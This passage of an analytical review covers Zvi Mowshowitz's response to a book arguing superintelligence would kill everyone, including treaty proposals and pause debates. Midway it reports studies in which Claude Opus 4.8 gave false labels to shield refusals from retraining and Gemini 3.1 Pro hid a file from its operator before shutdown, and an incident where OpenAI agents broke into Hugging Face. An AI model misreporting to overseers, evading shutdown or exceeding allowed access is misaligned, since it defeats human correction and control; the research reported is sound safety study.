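The approach he takes most seriously comes from Janus, a pseudonymous writer who studies language models. As Mowshowitz understands it, developers would aim for an AI that wants to do what they *should* have meant. Such an AI would help correct their mistakes, so they wouldn't have to specify human values exactly. Janus sees evidence in recent models that this aim is broad enough to achieve on the first try. Mowshowitz suggests that doing so might take a better version of whatever Anthropic did with Claude Opus 3. He isn't optimistic about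 the approach, but he can imagine worlds in which it works, and he says this is much of the reason for his "probably".

Mowshowitz says that to change his mind, a counterargument would have to show that the chances of success are much higher than Yudkowsky and Soares believe, either because the problem lacks the features that make it so dangerous or because somebody has a method that should work. He would want humanity to be a "very large" favourite to succeed. If he ever came to support building superintelligence, he expects it would be because a new approach had removed many of the fatal features.

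### Does a capable AI have to want anything?

Kelsey Piper writes in *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* (The Argument, 2025) that the only question that matters is whether the book's central claim is correct. A reviewer for the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, in a review reposted in 2026, thinks Yudkowsky and Soares fail to establish that claim because of a gap in their third chapter, on how AIs learn to want things.

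*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses the example of a robotaxi. An AI that memorizes the route from Toronto's city hall to its airport is useless in Los Angeles. One that can map any city and plan its own route is far more useful and, in the reviewer's account of the chapter, has to want to reach its destination. The reviewer disagrees, arguing that the taxi finds a way around a closed road for the same reason that a chess program defends its queen, which is that it computes an output from an input. In the reviewer's view, this does not explain why the AI would have lasting goals or resist attempts to change them.

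Mowshowitz adds that the argument fails if any of its five premises is false. The premises are that an AI will develop preferences, that these will conflict with human values, that the AI will act to remove humanity, that it will succeed, and that people will be unable to learn by trial and error. If each premise has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion has a 59% chance. That is enough to support Mowshowitz's "probably", but 98% confidence would require about 99.6% for each premise.

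In reply to a similar argument, Mowshowitz said that ruling out one path to disaster doesn't make people safe, because others remain. He is right about the overall danger, and people gradually giving up control is one of those other paths. But Yudkowsky and Soares's near certainty still depends on the premises they defend.

Part of the dispute about wanting is only verbal. The reviewer asks for "genuine" preferences, while Yudkowsky and Soares mean behaviour, and a chess program can beat a human player whether or not it really wants to win. But Stockfish steers only what happens on the board and does nothing to stop anyone from switching off the computer. For an AI to act like Sable, its aims would have to extend to the world outside its task and last long enough to be worth protecting, and the behavioural definition doesn't show that they will.

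The reviewer reposted the piece with a note about new evidence from Anthropic, which seemed to show models making decisions according to the expected consequences. The evidence comes from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave AI judges 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an operator's request on ethical grounds, and asked whether Sonnet had followed instructions. The correct label was always "non-compliant". In one version, they told the judges that Anthropic would use transcripts with this label to train future models *not* to behave that way. Claude Opus 4.8 then gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 attempts. When the "compliant" label would discourage the behaviour instead, Opus was wrong 3.3% of the time.

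These figures are for Opus 4.8 alone, although the reviewer's note attributes them to "the models". In the first version, four other Claude models gave the wrong label 62% to 86% of the time, while four models from other companies did so 1% to 14% of the time. Lynch and colleagues warn against reading this as a ranking, since they chose refusals that Claude models were likely to care about. Opus 4.8 was correct 92.2% of the time under a stricter definition of compliance. But when they kept the original definition and let the judges decline to answer, Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong label 16.7% of the time.

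A model that could have declined but gave a false answer instead was steering towards an outcome nobody had asked for. This is evidence of wanting in the behavioural sense, but it is weaker evidence for alien goals, because many people also value protecting refusals to help with mass surveillance. It also doesn't show that the preference lasts beyond a single answer. In another of the team's simulations, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was told to shut down gracefully when asked, but it backed up its memory files first and hid a file from its operator. That looks more like a goal an AI would protect, though the researchers were searching for failures of this kind and describe only one such run.

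A commenter on the repost thought a clearer example was a real incident from July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The commenter took this as a case of AIs wanting to pass a test. If that reading is right, the incident fits Mowshowitz's letters, because OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' abilities and the agents wanted to pass. Unlike Stockfish, the agents also went far outside their task.

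Events have therefore done more than Mowshowitz's few sentences in 2025 to strengthen the premise that capable AIs develop drives of their own. He gives less argument for what follows from that premise. When Collier complained that Yudkowsky and Soares treat it as obvious that a flourishing humanity wouldn't be the best way to serve an AI's strange purposes, he answered that it *is* obvious and that he would "die on this hill". His reason is that if an AI pushes almost any goal to its limit, the best solution is unlikely to include people. But that applies only to an AI that maximizes something, and he describes humans as intelligent beings that mostly don't. To rule out a superintelligence that doesn't maximize either, he relies on the claim that a sufficiently advanced mind would always steer deliberately, which his review covers in two sentences.

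## 2025 and after: the proposed ban and the dispute over recommending the book

Yudkowsky and Soares spend roughly the last third of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on how people could survive. The only way they see is for every country to stop developing AI systems more capable than the best existing ones. They don't think safety regulations would be enough, because no regulator knows which rules would make a superintelligence safe. They also don't think a ban in one country would be enough, because a superintelligence built elsewhere would still kill people worldwide.

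### The treaty proposal

Under the treaty, governments would move all the computing power that could train or run more powerful AIs to places where observers from several countries could watch it. Nobody knows how many GPUs it would take to build something fatal, so Yudkowsky and Soares would set the limit low. It would be illegal to have more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring.

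Clara Collier points out in *More Was Possible* (2025), her review for Asterisk, that companies use tens of thousands of GPUs to train a frontier model. If a company used 20,000 GPUs for 100 days, eight GPUs would need almost 700 years to do the same work. But better algorithms weaken any limit on hardware, including an eight-GPU limit. A training method a thousand times more efficient would cut those 700 years to about eight months. A limit on chips therefore won't stay effective without some limit on research, and Yudkowsky and Soares also want to outlaw publishing research into more efficient and powerful AI techniques.

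Mowshowitz's first reaction was that the threshold was insane. "What am I going to do, destroy the world with nine GPUs?" he asks in his 2025 review. He adds that "now we'd be talking price", treating the number as negotiable once countries accept that there should be one.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose force as a last resort. They imagine that the United States, Britain, China and Russia have joined the ban, but another nuclear power starts building a data centre to advance AI. The members would first explain that the data centre frightens them, ask the country not to build it, and offer it membership on equal terms. If it went ahead, they would destroy the data centre with cyberattacks, sabotage or conventional air strikes, even if the country threatened to respond with nuclear weapons.

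Mowshowitz expected jokes about nuking data centres, and replied that the proposal is an international treaty, enforced like any other. The comparison makes the proposal sound more ordinary than it is, because the country in the example never signed, and the members would be attacking a nuclear power for breaking rules it had not accepted.

### Where Mowshowitz stands

Mowshowitz does not endorse the ban. He writes in the review that he isn't convinced it is the only way to survive, and that readers will know if he changes his mind. He also says that a unilateral pause, where one company or country stops while others continue, would not help now. Yudkowsky and Soares don't ask for one either. They want governments to signal that they are open to a treaty rather than stop alone and fall behind.

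Mowshowitz wants governments to start building the ability to agree on and enforce a treaty, in case they need one. He also wants transparency about what AI developers are doing, and governments competent enough to use that information to judge whether and when a treaty is necessary and what form it should take.

In *More Reactions*, Mowshowitz calls the proposed ban "an extreme thing that I don't endorse", and his review is just as explicit. Earlier in the post, he advises people who believe, as he does, that smaller measures can make a real difference to pursue them "while also noting you would support the larger ask". That may seem to endorse the ban, but he is explaining how people with different beliefs should argue, not stating his own support.

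Mowshowitz supports a narrower ban. In October 2025 he signed a statement from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. He takes this to rule out only actions with a substantial chance of directly creating a superintelligence. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025), he explains that it is not a call to pause now or to stop building ordinary AI.

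Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, objected that any concrete version of the proposed ban would be much less pleasant to sign and would require a global body powerful enough to stop everyone. Mowshowitz replied that people can establish that they oppose something before working out how to prevent it. That defends signing the statement, but under an actual ban somebody would still have to decide in advance whether a particular training run might produce a superintelligence, which is hard. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly avoid this problem by setting their threshold extremely low.

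This position is at least consistent. Someone can think superintelligence would probably kill everyone and still think there is time to prepare, or that researchers might find a safe method first. But whether the plan works depends on when the warning comes. If countries need three years to negotiate a treaty and start enforcing it, they have to recognise the danger at least three years ahead. Preparation would shorten that time and transparency might bring the warning forward, so Mowshowitz is asking for the right things. They still might not be enough if, as he fears, people come to depend on AI too heavily before then.

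### Monitoring, China and personal freedom

Yudkowsky and Soares don't examine whether the monitoring is technically feasible. Mowshowitz believes it is, for whatever hardware governments choose to watch, if everyone involved wants it to work. He admits he doesn't know what to do in the long term about consumer GPUs or people pooling scattered machines, but he is betting that a serious effort would find an answer. He gives no technical argument for this confidence. A year later, supporters of a global pause still counted verification technology among the things they had to prepare.

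He is also hopeful about China, which he says shows many signs of being "remarkably open to coordination". He thinks the United States looks like the bigger obstacle to a deal. Yudkowsky and Soares are more cautious. They cite a short Chinese document from October 2023 that called for AI to remain under human control, but describe it as a weak signal. Agreeing with that principle is much easier for a government than letting foreign inspectors into its data centres.

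Mowshowitz then considers whether the treaty would create an authoritarian world, which the book doesn't discuss. He thinks it would not, and claims it would restrict practical freedom less than Britain's Online Safety Act. As evidence, he says the British "literally" want to see ID before people can access Wikipedia or the settings of an Nvidia GPU on a home computer.

A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that he gave no source or explanation for this strong claim. The reader had asked ChatGPT, which answered that the law didn't require this, though parts of it were unclear enough to worry people. The reader was right. The Act, which Parliament passed in 2023, places duties on services where users share content, on search engines and on pornography sites. Since July 2025, services that allow pornography, or material encouraging suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, have had to use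 effective age checks to keep children away from it. They can do this by checking ID or estimating a person's age from their face, for example.

The Act doesn't cover graphics card settings or require people to show ID to read Wikipedia. But the Wikimedia Foundation went to court in 2025 because it feared Wikipedia would fall into the Act's strictest category. Sites in that category have to offer adult users a way to verify their identity, which worried the foundation because many of its volunteer editors are anonymous.

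Mowshowitz could have made a better argument without the comparison. Hardly anyone owns nine top-end AI chips, so the hardware limit would not affect most people's daily lives. The limit on publishing research is harder to defend as a minor restriction because it would make some scientific papers illegal, and he doesn't consider it when he compares the two regimes.

### Whether to recommend the book

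Mowshowitz still recommended *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to everyone. He calls it the best treatment of the problem he has seen for non-experts, though he notes that he isn't its intended reader. He was impressed by the presentation, which uses simple language and better examples than Yudkowsky and Soares had used before.

Collier wasn't the intended reader either. She names Mowshowitz and Scott Alexander as prominent bloggers who recommend the book despite being much less certain of its main claim. She worries about superintelligence too, but doesn't think everything that raises the alarm must be good. "Details matter," she writes, because different accounts of how AI might take over call for different research and policies. She thinks the chip limits follow from a belief in fast takeoff, a sudden jump from AI below human level to AI far above it. She complains that Yudkowsky and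 Soares give this idea two sentences in their introduction and never defend it.

Mowshowitz found her review very disappointing, given Asterisk's usual standards. He replied that the argument doesn't depend on a fast takeoff or a single superintelligence, and that several competing ones would be more dangerous because everyone would have less room for caution. He has the better case on the threshold, because Yudkowsky and Soares defend it by saying that nobody knows the fatal number, which would be true even if AI improved gradually.

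But Collier's broader point still holds. If researchers can learn to control stronger systems by studying weaker ones, a total ban would give up useful research, and how much they can learn depends on how smoothly AI improves. *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), a reply from another longtime Asterisk reader, agrees that details matter but cites Alexander's review as a better example of disputing them without losing sight of the main issue.

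Collier also argues that Yudkowsky and Soares ignore evidence that doesn't suit them. They cite "Sydney", the persona of a Microsoft chatbot that turned on a journalist in 2023, as a sign of how strange AIs can become. They don't mention that developers have since made such open hostility very rare, even though ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users by the time she was writing. She doesn't expect the same fixes to work on much more capable systems, but thinks readers should hear about them. She also makes the more general charge that Yudkowsky and Soares have failed to update their views. Mowshowitz replies that modern AI differs from what they once imagined, but not in ways that change the conclusion.

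Other critics agreed with more of the argument but disliked how Yudkowsky and Soares made it. Shakeel Hashim, reviewing the book for Transformer, a publication about AI, thought the core case fairly intuitive but found the prose smug, tortuous and so painful that 233 pages felt endless. He considered this a serious problem for people asking governments for such drastic action. He also thought that they spent too little time explaining why their proposed measures were the right ones, and that they described those measures in the most shocking way possible.

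In *Reactions*, Mowshowitz writes that he liked the style but that it isn't for everyone. He adds that what looks like bad writing about AI is often a defence against misreadings, some deliberate, that writers wouldn't expect unless they had already met them. This may explain the laboured parables, but it doesn't answer Hashim's complaint about the policies. Readers disagreed so much about the prose that it is hard to draw any conclusion. According to *More Reactions*, Kelsey Piper preferred the second half, while the journalist Timothy Lee, who doubts the central arguments, liked the first few chapters best.

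Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, took a position between these. He called the book's first two parts the best available explanation of the risk for a general audience, but suggested skipping the third. He objects that Yudkowsky and Soares shift from arguing "with today's techniques, everyone dies" to arguing "everyone dies". By the time anyone builds a superintelligence, researchers may have spent years working with powerful AI and seen it misbehave in ways they could study. He thinks this gives people many chances to reduce the risk, so he favours more incremental measures.

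Mowshowitz answered that he didn't see Shlegeris say what the important differences would be. Shlegeris had given these examples but didn't show that they would be enough. The two are closer on policy than that exchange suggests, since Mowshowitz also believes smaller measures can help.

Mowshowitz defends the proposed ban, though he doesn't endorse it, because he thinks people should say what they believe is necessary. Some critics wanted Yudkowsky and Soares to ask for something politically realistic, because even a 1% reduction in risk is worth having. He replied that this makes sense only if the realistic measures would work, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt. He added that demands far outside mainstream opinion have sometimes succeeded, as with the abolition of slavery, and that opponents will associate everyone with the most extreme view whatever anyone asks for.

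A month later he took that last danger more seriously. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Mowshowitz didn't sign it but was glad it existed. In October 2025 he said he had been wrong to be glad, because people had used the letter for years to mock anyone who worried about advanced AI. A much more drastic demand in a widely read book would probably have the same effect.

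### His position in 2026

Mowshowitz still put his p(doom) at about 70% in early 2026, when he appeared on *Zvi's Mic Works!* (2026), an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He had become more hopeful about Anthropic's approach to alignment because he saw signs that its models wanted to become better, not only to keep the values they had. A model that only copies its values into its successor will lose a little each time. If 95% survived each copy, about 60% would be left after ten. A model that tries to improve might correct such losses. But his estimate didn't change, because AI was also advancing faster than he wanted and the American government was in a damaging dispute with Anthropic.

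Mowshowitz refused to support Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed moratorium on building data centres in the United States. He was happy to work with Sanders on the danger of AI killing people, but he argued that under a moratorium factories would keep making as many chips as they could, and the chips would go to data centres abroad, possibly under Chinese control.

Some campaigners thought Mowshowitz had become too friendly to the industry. Holly Elmore, who leads the protest group PauseAI US, accused him on Twitter of going easy on Anthropic. He thought her confrontational style was driving away likely allies, but said he had recommended her group to donors two years in a row and wanted to keep hearing its point of view.

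His position began to shift that summer, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Employees of the leading AI companies had signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking for the ability to slow AI development later. Mowshowitz supported the request, and in *Pick Your Poison* (2026), recorded on 4 August, he described two developments that would make him want to use that ability. The main one is large-scale automation of AI research, where each model helps train the next and the cycle shrinks from months to weeks. The other is a threat from biological weapons or cyberattacks that defenders can't get ahead of.

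He doesn't think delaying public releases would help much, because companies could keep using unreleased models to build better ones. He would instead restrict training runs and perhaps the computing power available to unreleased models, though he had thought about the second idea for only thirty seconds. He also wants an antitrust waiver so AI companies can make safety agreements, similar talks with China, and early work on equipment for monitoring a deal.

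He argues that slowing down usually does little harm. Someone who always uses models three months behind the best gets everything three months late. That is a great loss only if AI is improving explosively, in which case the danger is much greater too.

Later that month, Mowshowitz wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026) that he did not think a full pause was warranted "at this time", but that this could quickly change. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving had argued that the situation was so dangerous that a company should stop even if its rivals didn't, and that this would make it easier for them to stop too. Mowshowitz didn't yet agree, but was "a lot less confident about this than I was two weeks ago". His first trigger was also close to being met. He quoted with approval a warning from the policy analyst Samuel Hammond that several American companies were about to automate AI research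 completely.

The argument over whether AI companies should stop unilaterally grew in the autumn. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, attacked the idea that careful companies must stop whatever their rivals do. If a global pause fails, he wants those companies to be in the lead, so that they can use that lead for alignment research just before anyone builds a superintelligence. Irving replied in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that a company could pause conditionally, moving its researchers to safety and product work and resuming if no others followed.

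In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) goes further, writing on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then make an all-out attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, development would resume as slowly as the competition allowed. In August, Mowshowitz had supported the talks but not yet the pause.
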